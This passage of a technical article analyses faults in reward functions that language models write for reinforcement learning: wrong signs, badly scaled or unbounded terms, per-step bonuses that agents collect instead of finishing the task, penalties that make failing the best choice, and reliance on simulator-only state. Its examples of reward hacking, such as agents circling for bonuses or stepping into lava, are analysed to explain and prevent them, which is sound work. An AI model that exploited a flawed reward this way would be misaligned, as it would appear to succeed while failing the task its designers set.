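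A collision penalty with the wrong sign can mislead a system that learns from training results. When the log shows many collisions, the penalty appears too weak, and the natural response is to increase its weight, which makes the problem worse. If a search happens to lower the weight, collisions will fall, and the search may settle on a value close to zero. The function then has almost no collision term, though its code still contains a line labelled as a collision penalty. Revisions that change only the weights leave the wrong sign in place. Eureka's prompt also lets GPT-4 rewrite or discard a term, which could remove the error.

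A negative weight would repair the collision term by correcting its sign, but the other faulty terms need new code. With a negative weight, Eureka's speed penalty becomes a bonus that is zero at the limit of 0.5, jumps to almost 0.2 just above it, and then fades as speed increases. This slows down a hand that is spinning very fast, but it also rewards a slow hand for exceeding the limit. When an absolute value has removed the difference between forwards and backwards, no weight can restore it.

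### Evidence from newer models

Most of the direct evidence on signs in generated reward code comes from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. Research on other tasks shows that language models still make sign errors. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studies cases in mathematics where a model writes a value of the right size with the wrong sign. In one case, the model wrote +120 instead of −120 for a term in a determinant calculation, and its final answer was 323 instead of 83. The same error would reverse a reward term, but the study does not cover reward code, so it does not show how often the error occurs there.

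The audit by Wang and colleagues is more relevant. It used Claude Haiku 4.5 and identified misread interfaces, bonuses that agents accumulate without finishing the task and, less often, rewards too weak to matter. It has no category for wrong signs, which is weak evidence that they are uncommon in such tasks. Most terms there are bonuses for events like picking up a key, so a model has little reason to subtract anything. A model has many more chances to get a direction wrong in robot rewards, which involve distances, speeds and rotations.

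A sign error could also trigger the wrong automatic warning in that system. After a short training run, the system warns the model that the reward may be too weak if both the success rate and the average reward are below 0.1. Suppose a function gives −0.2 for picking up the key instead of +0.2. The agent learns to leave the key alone, so it never opens the door, and both numbers stay near zero. If the model responds to the warning by doubling the number without checking its sign, the penalty for picking up the key rises to 0.4.

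## Terms that are too large, too small or without limit

A reward term can measure the right quantity with the right sign and still spoil the reward through its size. A dominating term outweighs the others, so the agent learns to satisfy it and neglects the rest of the task. An inert term changes the reward too little to influence what the agent learns. An unbounded term has no upper limit, so its influence depends on how far the agent can push the quantity it measures. These faults often occur together, because a dominating term makes the others inert.

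Changing a term's weight is often enough to fix a bad scale, though it can't fix a wrong sign. It is hard to know which weight to change and by how much.

### Measuring a term's influence

Because the reward is a sum of terms, so is the return: G = G1 + G2 + ... + Gn, where each Gi is the discounted total of one weighted term over an episode. A term's share of the return, Gi / G, can be a badly misleading measure of its importance, because learning depends on comparisons between behaviours. A term that adds the same amount to the return of every behaviour cancels out of the comparison, however large it is.

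Text2Reward's back-flip function is a good example. At each step it adds the raw speed of the foot joint and the forward velocity, with backward velocity counted tenfold as a loss. Besides its supposed penalty of 100 for touching the ground, it subtracts 50 if the robot or its foot joint is almost still. Next to a joint speed of perhaps 5, the −100 looks overwhelming. But a negative angle in the thigh or leg joint is enough to trigger it, and in the standard simulator model of this robot those joints bend only between 0 and −150 degrees. The robot therefore pays the 100 on nearly every step, whatever it does. With made-up but plausible speeds, a typical step looks like this:

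| Term | Standing still | Moving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-joint speed | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| "Touching ground" penalty | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| Low-speed penalty | −50 | 0 | 50 |
| Forward velocity | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | −150 | −94 | 56 |

The largest number in the function makes no difference here. The −50 matters most, because it heavily penalizes standing still. Once the robot keeps moving, both constants mostly stop affecting which movement earns more reward, and the raw speeds determine it instead. That probably helps explain why the robot that Xie and colleagues trained succeeded in every recorded attempt, even though the function's constants look badly scaled.

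This reasoning assumes that every episode has the same length. If a fall ended the episode, a robot losing about 94 points a step would score highest by falling immediately.

A better measure uses a sample of episodes with varied behaviour and computes

share of term i = Cov(Gi, G) / Var(G)

The shares add up to 1. A constant gets zero, and a term that works against the others gets a negative share. For the two behaviours in the table, the low-speed penalty has 89%, the joint speed 9%, the forward velocity 2% and the −100 has 0%. The shares depend on which episodes are sampled. If none contains a collision, a collision penalty gets a share of zero even if it would dominate after a crash, so the sample should include episodes from both clumsy and skilled policies.

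A term's average size is a worse guide. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) includes a Eureka-style prompt that tells the model to rescale terms of much larger magnitude than the others. Following that instruction here would mean rescaling the −100.

### When one term outweighs the rest

Suppose a reward function gives a robot dog its forward speed v at each step and subtracts an effort penalty of 0.5·w·v², where w is the penalty's weight. The reward v − 0.5·w·v² is highest at v = 1/w, so the dog walks at 1 m/s when w = 1 and at 0.1 m/s when w = 10. With w = 10, the penalty still has the correct form and sign, but its weight is so large that the dog barely walks.

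*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which adapts Eureka for real robots, warns that safety terms added to a finished reward function can dominate it and make the robot overly conservative. A designer may want to add such terms because policies can score well in simulation by overexerting the motors. Ma, Liang and colleagues instead put the safety requirements in the prompt, so that the model writes and weights all the terms together. They support the warning by argument rather than measurement, and present the model's ability to balance the terms as a hypothesis.

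A fixed bonus can also be too large or too small relative to the rest of the reward. Eureka adds a constant success bonus to the reward the model writes. A bonus of 10 equals 100 steps of reward from a function that gives 0.1 a step, but only a tenth of a step from one that gives 100. Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Text2Touch*, with a robot hand that turns objects by touch. They let the language model scale the success bonus and a penalty for ending the episode early, and tested five models with 100 generated functions for each model and prompt.

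With Eureka's original prompt, the solve rate was 0% for all five models. With the scalable bonus and penalty plus a full list of variable names and types, it ranged from 10% for Llama 3.1 to 84% for GPT-4o. The list alone left every model at 0%. The scalable terms alone were enough for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 but not for the other three. Scaling therefore seems to have been necessary on this task. However, the penalty for ending early was also new and may account for part of the gain.

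Giving a term more weight may not even improve the result on that term. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a language model to write process models, which are formal descriptions of workflows, using a reward that combined several measures of quality. Three versions with altered weights did worse on every measure, including the ones they were meant to improve. According to the paper, the model's outputs already scored much alike on the measure with the most weight, so comparing them gave the algorithm little to learn from.

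### Terms without an upper limit

A raw velocity term keeps growing as long as the agent can accelerate. The designer wants this if the task is to run as fast as possible, as it was for Eureka's ant, but it becomes a fault when the other terms have fixed sizes.

Suppose a robot receives a reward equal to its speed in m/s at each step of a 100-step episode, without discounting, and loses 100 points if it falls. Running safely at 2 m/s earns 200. Sprinting at 4 m/s and falling on the last step earns 400 − 100 = 300, so the agent learns to sprint and fall. The same penalty would be large enough for a robot with a top speed of 0.5 m/s, which could earn only 50 from speed in the whole episode. A designer who checks the terms early in training, when the agent hardly moves, may find that the penalty dominates, although the velocity term may make it almost irrelevant by the end of training.

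Another term or the physics sometimes limits a term that has no cap of its own. For lifting a cube, GPT-4 wrote an uncapped bonus of 0.1 for every metre above the goal height. The same function subtracts 0.4 for every metre between the cube and that height, so each metre above it still lowers the reward by 0.3. The back-flip function's limit comes from the strength of the motor, which restricts how fast the foot joint can turn.

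### Clipping, squashing and flat regions

The simplest repair is clipping, which cuts a value off at a fixed limit. If the running robot earns min(v, 2) instead of v, the sprint that ends in a fall earns 200 − 100 = 100, which is less than the safe run earns. But all speeds above 2 m/s now earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to run faster than that. A clip at the lower end can do more harm. The term max(1 − d, 0), where d is the distance to a target in metres, is zero beyond 1 m, so an arm that starts farther away gets no more guidance than a sparse reward would give it.

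Clipping a term to a fixed range sometimes has no effect. The reward function that Ma and colleagues print for turning an object limits exp(−10 × distance) to the range from 0 to 1, but the value is already in that range because distance is never negative.

Exponentials and the tanh function bound a term smoothly. They never become completely flat, but they can come close:

| Distance d (m) | exp(−10d) | exp(−2d) | 1 − tanh(5d) |
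|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.37 | 0.013 |
| 1.0 | 0.00005 | 0.14 | 0.00009 |

The reaching function used exp(−10d) with a weight of 1 and subtracted an effort penalty of 0.05 for a moderate movement. Suppose the gripper is 50 cm from the target, moves 1 cm closer in one step and then stays there. The distance term is about 0.0007 higher at each later step, which adds up to 0.045 over 100 steps at γ = 0.99. This is slightly less than the 0.05 penalty, so the movement lowers the total reward. From 5 cm away, the same movement adds about 4. Moving all the way from 50 cm would add far more reward than the penalties subtract, but the arm would have to discover this by chance, because the first small movements toward the target lower the total.

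Text2Reward's functions and the expert-written ones for the same benchmark often use 1 − tanh(5d), where d is the distance to the target. This term equals 2 / (e^(10d) + 1). It falls less steeply than exp(−10d) close to the target, but at long range it is almost exactly twice exp(−10d), which is no real improvement.

The constant inside the exponential, often called a temperature, sets how quickly the term fades. With exp(−2d), moving 1 cm closer from a distance of 50 cm adds about ten times as much reward as with exp(−10d), but from 5 cm it adds less than a third as much. GPT-4 raised the constant in Eureka's rotation term from 20 to 30, which made the term better at correcting small errors and worse at correcting large ones. If the term's fault with reversed signs is set aside, the reward for an object a quarter-turn from its target fell from 0.05 to 0.01, while the gap between a perfect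 orientation and one 30 degrees off grew from 0.29 to 0.40. The code's variable names make this effect easy to get wrong, because a temperature usually divides the exponent, so raising it widens the curve, but in Eureka's code it multiplies the exponent, so raising it narrows the curve.

A logarithmic reward keeps changing noticeably over a wider range of distances. In a Text2Reward function for opening a cabinet door, GPT-4 rewarded closeness to the handle with −log(d), where d is the distance to the handle. This reward rises by 2.3 whenever the distance shrinks tenfold, whether from 1 m to 10 cm or from 1 cm to 1 mm. But −log(d) grows without limit as d approaches zero, so the function adds 0.00001 to the distance and clips the result at 10.

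### Weights that hide the units

Normalisation divides each term by its typical size or range, so that equal weights mean roughly equal influence. Generated code often skips this step. In the cube-lifting function, GPT-4 gave a weight of 0.4 to the distance between gripper and cube, 0.4 to the cube's distance from its goal height, and 0.2 to the grasp. Lifting has twice the weight of grasping but adds less to the reward. The cube has to rise only about 18 cm, so lifting it all the way adds 0.07 at each step, while holding it adds 0.2. The expert-written function divides the height gained by the height required, so a full lift adds 1, compared with 0.25 for a grasp.

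Normalisation can make rewards inconsistent if the program estimates a term's spread during training. The estimate shifts as the policy improves, so the same behaviour earns different rewards early and late in training. Normalisation also magnifies a term that barely varies, along with any noise in it. For example, dividing by a spread of 0.001 multiplies the term by 1,000.

A model can also copy a negligible term from a human-written reward function. The cabinet-door function penalises large actions with a weight of one millionth, so an action of size 3 lowers the reward by 0.000003, while opening the door adds at least 5. Nearly the same line appears in the benchmark's expert-written reward for pushing a chair, which may well have been the worked example in GPT-4's prompt.

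### Weak shaping or failed training?

The rarest fault in the MiniGrid audit by Wang and colleagues was what they call weak or negligible shaping, in which the bonuses are too small compared with the reward for finishing the task. They could not reliably distinguish this fault from failed training.

An agent that never reaches the key earns no bonus for it, whether the bonus is worth 0.01 or 1. In both cases, the log shows almost no reward and no successes. The system's automatic warning relies on those two numbers, so it cannot distinguish weak bonuses from bonuses the agent failed to find. Running the reward function on a recorded episode in which the agent succeeds would test this directly. If the bonuses add almost nothing there, they are weak. If they add a lot, the agent failed to find them.

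The learning algorithm may be one reason weak bonuses rarely caused trouble. All the agents in these experiments were trained with PPO, and many implementations of PPO rescale each batch of experience by its own spread before updating the policy. After this rescaling, the absolute size of a small bonus hardly matters if it is the only reward in the batch.

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the warning. Average success fell from 93% to 64% on DoorKey-8×8, in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, but rose from 71% to 100% on KeyCorridor. Both changes are weak evidence, because each average comes from three runs and one failed run can move it by 33 points. It was also hard to tell where to set the warning's threshold, since halving it and tripling it each gave slightly better results on DoorKey than the default.

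### Searching for better weights

When the terms are sound and only the weights are wrong, a language model can search for better weights. Xie, Xu and colleagues tested this with ERFSL, their reward-writing system for underwater vehicles. ERFSL first prompts GPT-4o to estimate each term's typical value and choose weights that bring the terms to a similar scale. It then trains policies with five sets of weights, summarises the logs, and prompts GPT-4o to choose which weights to raise or lower. The table gives the average number of search rounds, over five repetitions, before the vehicles met all the requirements.

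| Starting weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced by estimated values | 0.4 | – |
| Chosen without balancing | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Energy penalty 500 times too large | 5.2 | 8.6 |

The mean of 0.4 and standard deviation of 0.49 imply that three of the five balanced starts needed no search and the other two needed one round each. GPT-4o mini could not do the balancing step properly, so its first cell is empty.

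With the oversized energy penalty, the vehicles saved energy and let the sensors' data overflow, much like the creeping robot dog. GPT-4o identified the problem from the log summaries. It changed the weight by a factor of 5, then took larger steps, and made them smaller again once the overflows declined. Dividing by 5 each round would undo a factor of 500 in about four rounds, and halving would take nine. GPT-4o was therefore close to the first rule and the smaller model to the second, though either rule would work only if the faulty weight were already known. At five training runs per round, the average search took about 26 runs with GPT-4o and 43 with the smaller model, so a good starting point saves a lot of computation.

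A baseline modelled on Eureka did much worse. It made small, random changes and tended to raise other weights instead of lowering the energy penalty. Only the ratios between weights affect which policy is best, so raising the other three weights 500-fold would also have worked, but raising one or two of them a little would not. These numbers come from the same single task as the reversed-penalty test, so they may not hold for other tasks.

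Conventional numerical methods may be better than language models at setting the terms' weights. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the language model write the terms but sets their weights by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next values to try. On a set of simulated robot tasks, this converged 35% faster on average than letting the language model tune the weights. *MLREF* (2026) reports that weights set by a language model alone are inconsistent from one iteration to the next. Its system combines the language model's judgement of each term with the measured correlation between that term and performance.

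When GPT-4o designed rewards for a car-racing game in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), it mostly wrote the same reward with different weights. It chose the terms and weights together, and many of its functions trained poor drivers. The researchers took as a reference one generated function whose agent had outperformed GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing agent. They then adjusted only the weights of the other functions to match the reference as closely as possible on recorded races. After this tuning, the average correlation with the reference was almost 1.

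The researchers retrained agents with the tuned weights for two of the poor functions. One improved, while the other finished in better positions but collided more often than the reference agent. A near-perfect correlation can miss such a difference if collisions are rare in the recorded races, because a badly weighted collision term then has little effect on it. The method can show that the weights were at fault, but it can't find the right weights for a new task because it needs a good reward function to copy.

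## Terms that agents collect without doing the task

In reward flooding, a small bonus that the agent can collect at every step outweighs the reward for finishing the task. For example, an agent might get 0.02 at every step and 1 for finishing, which ends the episode. By finishing, it gives up all the bonuses it could still have collected. If those add up to more than 1, the best policy is to put off the task for as long as possible.

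### When small bonuses outweigh the goal

An agent that collects a bonus b at every step from now on has a return of

b + γ·b + γ²·b + ... = b / (1 − γ)

A bonus of b per step, collected indefinitely, has a discounted value of b/(1 − γ), or 100b at γ = 0.99. It is therefore worth more than an immediate finishing reward S whenever b is larger than (1 − γ)·S, which is S/100 in this case.

Wang and colleagues describe a generated reward function for the key-and-door task DoorKey-8×8 that gave 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, collecting this bonus on every step forever is worth 2.0, while reaching the goal is worth at most 1.

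That comparison slightly exaggerates the problem, because an agent walking in circles also has to turn, and an agent heading for the goal also walks forward. Suppose the route to the goal takes 30 steps, 20 of them forward, and a lap of the starting room takes 14 forward steps and 4 turns. In MiniGrid's standard version, the goal reward shrinks slightly with every step, up to a limit of 640 steps.

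| Discounted value | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Forward bonuses on the way | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Total for finishing | 1.06 | 0.42 |
| Circling until time runs out | 1.55 | 0.31 |

At γ = 0.99, circling earns more than finishing even one step from the goal, where finishing would earn about 0.98. At γ = 0.95, finishing earns more under the same code. The discount factor is a setting of the training algorithm and doesn't appear in the prompt that Wang and colleagues print, so the model couldn't check its bonus against it, although the prompt did include an instruction to make bonuses one-time.

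A 5% success rate is no worse than using no shaping, since agents trained on the sparse reward alone succeeded 2.3% of the time. The harm is easier to see on tasks that agents can learn without shaping. On the smaller DoorKey-5×5, agents succeeded 99.8% of the time with the sparse reward and 85.3% with one-shot generated rewards. Training on one of those generated functions with ten random seeds gave the same result each time, so the failures probably came from the functions and not from bad luck in training. The paper doesn't report how many of the functions were flooded.

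Flooding was the most common fault in a sample of 49 functions that the system had sent back for revision. Wang and colleagues labelled 23 of them as flooded and 17 as based on a misreading of the interface. These shares don't apply to generated rewards in general, because the sample left out functions that had worked the first time. The main fault was flooding in the robot tasks and misread interfaces in MiniGrid.

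### A bonus for holding the key

A per-step bonus can delay learning even when finishing the task is still the best policy. In another DoorKey-8×8 run, Haiku's first draft gives one-time rewards of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, plus 0.01 for every step the agent carries the key before opening the door. Wang and colleagues identify the per-step bonus as the source of flooding.

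Opening the door ends a stream of rewards worth up to 0.01 / 0.01 = 1.0, but the agent gets 0.25 immediately and the goal reward later. If the goal is 10 steps past the door, these two are worth about 1.12 together, which is more than the 1.0 given up. The break-even point is about 22 steps, and the grid is so small that a competent agent never needs that many, so the best policy under this reward still opens the door.

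But an agent in the middle of training is not yet competent. If it wanders for 100 steps between opening the door and reaching the goal, opening the door is worth only about 0.55, and standing still with the key is worth almost twice as much. PPO adjusts the policy according to the reward that the agent's current behaviour earns, so the agent may first learn to keep the key. It then gets little of the practice beyond the door that would make opening it worthwhile.

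The same draft subtracts 0.02 per step in the last fifth of the episode, perhaps to discourage this kind of delay. The penalty totals 2.56 over those 128 steps. But when the agent picks up the key, the penalty is still about 500 steps away, so discounting reduces its total to less than 0.01.

The draft reached 29% success in a probe run, a short training run made only to test the reward. Haiku then removed the holding bonus, and the next two versions reached 67% and 78%. The final version reached 99%, but after six times as much training as the probe runs had. The revisions also changed several things at once, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from removing the bonus.

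One of the listed improvements has no effect on the reward. Wang and colleagues say the final function tracks the agent's progress across the grid, but the printed code only records the farthest position and adds no reward for it. The remaining terms are the two one-time bonuses, with the door's raised to 0.3, and a penalty of 0.05 a step once the agent has stood in one place for more than 60 steps.

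### The robot that would not let go

Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 write a reward for placing cube A on cube B and letting go. The trained robot stacked the cube but kept holding it. A person watched the videos and told GPT-4 that the robot should release the cube. After the next round the robot succeeded only some of the time, so the person asked for a denser reward.

The table shows roughly what each version gives per step once the cube is on its target, as far as the printed changes show.

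| Situation | First draft | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held, still moving | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Held, at rest | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Released, still moving | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Released, at rest | 5 | 10 | 10 |

In the first draft, the 3 points for holding the cube are about 1 each for having the gripper at the cube, grasping it, and having the cube at the target. An agent that lets go loses two of these until the cube is at rest, when the function gives 5 for success.

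Whether the robot should let go depends on what happens after success. The paper lists two training setups for this benchmark, one with γ = 0.95 and 200-step episodes and the other with γ = 0.85 and 100 steps, and doesn't specify which one it used for stacking. If the cube needs one step to settle, the returns under the first draft are:

| Behaviour | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold until time runs out | 60 | 20 |
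| Let go, and success ends the episode | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Let go, and the episode continues | 96 | 29 |

The robot was right to hold on if success ended the episode, but if the episode continued, letting go was much better and the robot had failed to learn it. Xie and colleagues say only that they kept the benchmark's default settings, but the results of the first revision make it very probable that the episodes continued. If success had ended them, holding the cube under the revised reward would have been worth 100 at γ = 0.95 and letting go only about 10, so the robot should have kept holding. Instead it began to let go, and in the best case human feedback raised the success rate from zero to almost 100%.

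So the first robot was probably stuck in the same way as the agent with the key. Letting go lowers the reward before it raises it. If the cube takes k steps to settle, letting go is better only if γ^k is above one half, which allows at most 13 steps at γ = 0.95 and 4 at γ = 0.85. A clumsy robot that knocks the cube off then gets a reward of about 1 per step. Unless it can pick the cube up again, letting go is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than half the time.

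The first revision probably worked because it rewards the robot for holding the cube still on the target. If the cube is already at rest when the gripper opens, the reward can go straight from 5 to 10. The terms that GPT-4 labelled as encouraging release seem to have contributed nothing. The first revision includes a bonus of 3 for letting go, but the line is apparently in a branch that runs only while the robot is grasping the cube, so it can only subtract 3. The second revision adds a release bonus for a cube at rest on the target, but the function returns before reaching that line for every such cube.

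Another of GPT-4's functions in the same paper, written for opening a cabinet door, gives the robot 1 point at every step when the handle is not moving, so the robot can collect this from the start without touching the door. Opening the door by 80 degrees adds 0.56 a step. At γ = 0.95, a swing that takes 20 steps loses about 13 points and gains about 7, so the robot scores higher by leaving the door shut. Yet Xie and colleagues report that rewards written without a worked example did better on door opening than those written with one. This may be because the simulator tolerates some movement. The expert-written reward for the same task counts the handle as static up to a speed of 0.1, and if the simulator's own check is similar, a robot that opened the door slowly would have kept the bonus throughout.

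### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Designers ran into this problem long before language models wrote rewards. In the 1990s, an agent riding a simulated bicycle earned a bonus for moving towards its destination and lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses that lack a particular form, and showed how to build bonuses that have it.

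The form starts from a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that is usually higher the closer the state is to the goal. For a step from state s to state s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discounted sum of F over an episode that goes through states s0, s1, ..., sT is

[γ·Φ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ·[γ·Φ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + ... = γ^T·Φ(sT) − Φ(s0)

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each transition subtracts the potential that the previous one added. Every potential between the first and the last therefore cancels out. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s0) is left, which is the same for every policy that starts from s0. All the returns shift by the same amount, so their order doesn't change.

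A loop that leaves a state and returns to it after k steps adds (γ^k − 1)·Φ(s). This is zero without discounting. With discounting, it is a small loss if the potential is positive and a gain if the potential is negative, such as minus the distance to the target. Even with a negative potential, the agent gains nothing by waiting instead of finishing. At 1 m from the target with γ = 0.99, standing still earns 0.01 a step, for a discounted total of 1 if it goes on forever, and finishing immediately earns the same 1.

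This form fixes the reward for the reaching arm from the beginning of this article. With 80 steps left and the gripper 3 cm from the target, hovering was worth about 41 under the original reward, and finishing was worth about 10.9. If the `near` term becomes a potential, with a value of 0.74 at that distance, hovering is worth −0.41 and finishing is worth 10 − 0.74 = 9.26.

Potential-based shaping would also have fixed the stacking reward if episodes had ended at success. With γ = 0.95 and potentials of 3 for holding the cube and 1 for having just released it, the discounted return from holding the cube is −3 for holding it forever and 1.75 for letting go. The difference of 4.75 is the success reward of 5 discounted by one step, the same difference that the sparse reward alone would have given.

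*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any added reward without this form may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. Not every such reward does this, and the bonus for holding the key apparently didn't.

The guarantee has conditions that a program can easily violate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that in episodes of finite length every terminal state needs a potential of zero. Suppose a grid has lava one step from the goal, and the code gives the lava cell a potential of 0.9 because it is close. An agent that dies there keeps the 0.9, discounted by the time it took, so it may learn to die there rather than take a long safe route. Cutting episodes off at a step limit also leaves some potential uncancelled, because the agent usually stops in a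 state whose potential isn't zero. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the original theorem as covering tasks that go on forever or end in an absorbing state, one that the agent never leaves. The γ in the formula must also match the one in the learning algorithm.

Even when all of this is right, the guarantee covers only which policy is best, not how quickly the agent finds it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning without limit by sending the agent to explore the wrong places. If the potential is highest in a dead end, the agent may spend most of its training there.

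### One-time milestones

Most of the useful bonuses in Haiku's MiniGrid rewards are given once per episode for reaching a milestone, such as 0.2 the first time the agent picks up the key. To avoid giving a bonus twice, the code stores a flag in a dictionary that lasts for the episode and checks it before giving the bonus.

The flag is needed because the agent can drop the key and pick it up again. Without the flag, repeating this would earn 0.2 every second step, a discounted total of about 10 at γ = 0.99, or ten times the reward for the goal. In its first revision, Haiku added a bonus for reaching a new farthest position. This bonus is safe for the same reason as a flagged milestone, since the agent can break its own record only a limited number of times.

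Wang and colleagues describe milestones as approximately potential-based. If the flags count as part of the state, the potential is the sum of the bonuses for the milestones reached, and each bonus is an increase in that potential. Exact potential-based shaping would also subtract a little at every later step and the rest at the end. With potentials of 0.2 for the key and 0.3 for the door, the agent would lose 0.005 a step after opening the door and 0.5 on reaching the goal. With milestones, the agent keeps the bonuses, so they can still change which policy is best.

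Suppose an agent can reach a goal worth 1 in 10 steps by an open path, or in 30 steps by a path with a locked door, and that opening the door after 15 steps earns 0.25. At γ = 0.99, the open path is worth 0.90, while the path through the door is worth 0.96 (0.74 for the goal and 0.22 for the door). A bonus meant to help the agent therefore leads it to take a route three times as long. In DoorKey every route goes through the door, so the same bonus doesn't cause this detour. Milestone bonuses are fairly safe when the agent can't finish without reaching the milestone, and much less safe when they reward one method among several.

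### Why generated code seldom uses potentials

Wang and colleagues state that their generated rewards do not generally have the potential-based form, and the code printed by Xie and colleagues mostly lacks it too. The prompts probably explain much of this. Text2Reward's prompt lists the usual components of a manipulation reward, including the distance from the gripper to the object and the difference between the object's state and its goal. These measure how good a situation is at one moment, and adding them up at every step rewards the agent for hovering and holding. The worked examples come from expert-written code that mostly adds up such terms in the same way.

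Text2Reward's interface also makes potential-based rewards harder to write. Its reward functions receive the action and can read the current state, but a potential-based reward also needs the previous state, so the code has to store it. The expert-written reward for turning a faucet stores the previous angle and rewards the change since then, but it passes that change through tanh, so forward and backward turns of the same total size may not cancel. Turning the faucet forward in ten steps of 0.1 radians adds 9.9 to the reward, while turning it back one radian in a single step subtracts only 4.8. A real arm moves in small steps both ways, so the difference would usually be tiny.

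Haiku's MiniGrid interface had nearly everything needed. It passes in a flag for whether the episode has terminated and a dictionary for storing values between steps. Only the discount factor is missing. With `has_key` and `door_open` equal to 0 or 1, the whole calculation takes three lines:

```python
phi = 0.0 if terminated else 0.2 * has_key + 0.3 * door_open
shaped_reward = reward + 0.99 * phi - state.get("phi", 0.0)
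state["phi"] = phi
```

It is safer to have the model supply only the potential and let ordinary code compute the rest, so that the model can't get the formula wrong. Several systems from 2026 impose the potential form on a model's guidance. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) puts a measure of progress into this form and proves that the shaped and sparse rewards have the same best policies. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses an extension of the theorem to potentials that change over time, so it can keep improving the potential during training. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* adds F to the reward before the learning algorithm receives it, but its pilot experiment ran without shaping, so it doesn't show whether the potential speeds up learning.

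Another approach is to let the model write any reward and then convert it into a form meant to leave the best policy unchanged. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* recounts that Harutyunyan and colleagues published such a conversion in 2015, and that Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that it can change the best policy. Behboudian's group proposed shrinking the shaping reward to zero by the end of training. That removes the lasting incentive to collect a term without doing the task, but an agent that has spent most of its training collecting the term may have little time left to learn the task.

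### Penalties that make quitting the best choice

A per-step penalty encourages an agent to end the episode early, which it can do by failing as well as by succeeding. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step changes the return of a T-step episode by c·(1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The size of this change grows with T, so a positive c favors long episodes and a negative c favors short ones.

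In one example grid world, the goal is worth 1, lava ends the episode with no reward, and each step carries a penalty of 0.02, with γ = 0.99. An agent that needs 20 steps to reach the goal gets a discounted return of 0.82 − 0.36 = 0.46, so it should go there. An agent that needs 100 steps gets 0.37 − 1.27 = −0.90, so it does better by stepping straight into the lava. Most agents are slow early in training, so they may learn to end the episode quickly in the lava before they learn the way to the goal.

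MiniGrid has a task of this kind, LavaGap, in which the agent must pass through a gap in a strip of lava. Agents trained on the sparse reward succeeded 64.4% of the time. For one-shot generated rewards, Wang and colleagues report 64.3% in their main table and 38.2% in another passage, which refers to corrected accounting of successes. The lower figure would make sense if some of the rewards drove agents into the lava, but the paper gives no cause and doesn't reconcile the two numbers.

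A negative reward at every step can also help. The function GPT-4 wrote for opening a cabinet door, when given a worked example, starts from −10 a step. With the gripper 1 cm from the handle and the door shut, the total is about −8. If opening the door ends the episode, the robot has a strong incentive to open it soon. With the same numbers, the robot could learn to fall over or leave the work area if that also ended the episode.

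An agent can also escape a penalty without ending the episode if the reward penalizes some kind of failure less than attempting the task. The expert-written reward for pushing a chair to a target, which Xie and colleagues print for comparison, seems to have this fault. Apart from a term for how close the hands are, the reward is about −9 a step for pushing an upright chair from 1 m away, −2 for a chair at rest on the target, and about −5 for a toppled chair. At γ = 0.95, a push that takes 40 steps has a discounted return of roughly −150, even with the chair standing on the target afterwards, while toppling it immediately gives about −106. GPT-4's version of the same reward subtracts 2 points for a chair tilted by more than 72 degrees, so the generated code avoids a mistake in the expert's.

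## Rewards that depend on what only the simulator knows

A simulator stores the exact position, speed and orientation of every object, and reward code can use any of these numbers. Privileged state is information that the simulator has exactly but a real robot's sensors cannot measure. In *Learning Task-Invariant Properties via Dreamer* (2026), the privileged state for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, includes the robot's own linear velocity, the friction coefficients, the position of its centre of mass and the contact forces on its feet.

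Using privileged state in a reward is often harmless, but it can set a task that the policy cannot learn, or leave the robot without a reward if training continues on hardware. A related fault is a reward that favours movements possible only in simulated physics.

### Why generated code uses privileged state

The prompt usually lists the simulator's variables without marking which ones a robot can measure. For the robot hand in Text2Touch, Field and colleagues used a prompt that lists more than 70 variables. The joint velocities and the object's exact position appear on consecutive lines and have the same data type.

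| Variable in the prompt | Meaning | Available on the real hand? |
|---|---|---|
| `hand_joint_vel` | Joint velocities | Yes, from joint sensors |
| `tip_object_contacts` | Which fingertips touch the object | Yes, from touch sensors |
| `obj_base_pos` | Object's exact position | No |
| `obj_base_linvel` | Object's exact velocity | No |

Like Eureka's, the prompt forbids variables that don't exist in the simulator, but `obj_base_pos` does exist there, so the rule allows it. The prompt also includes the code that assembles the policy's observations, which include the object's mass and centre of mass. That policy runs only in simulation, so a language model would be wrong to infer from its observations what the real robot can sense.

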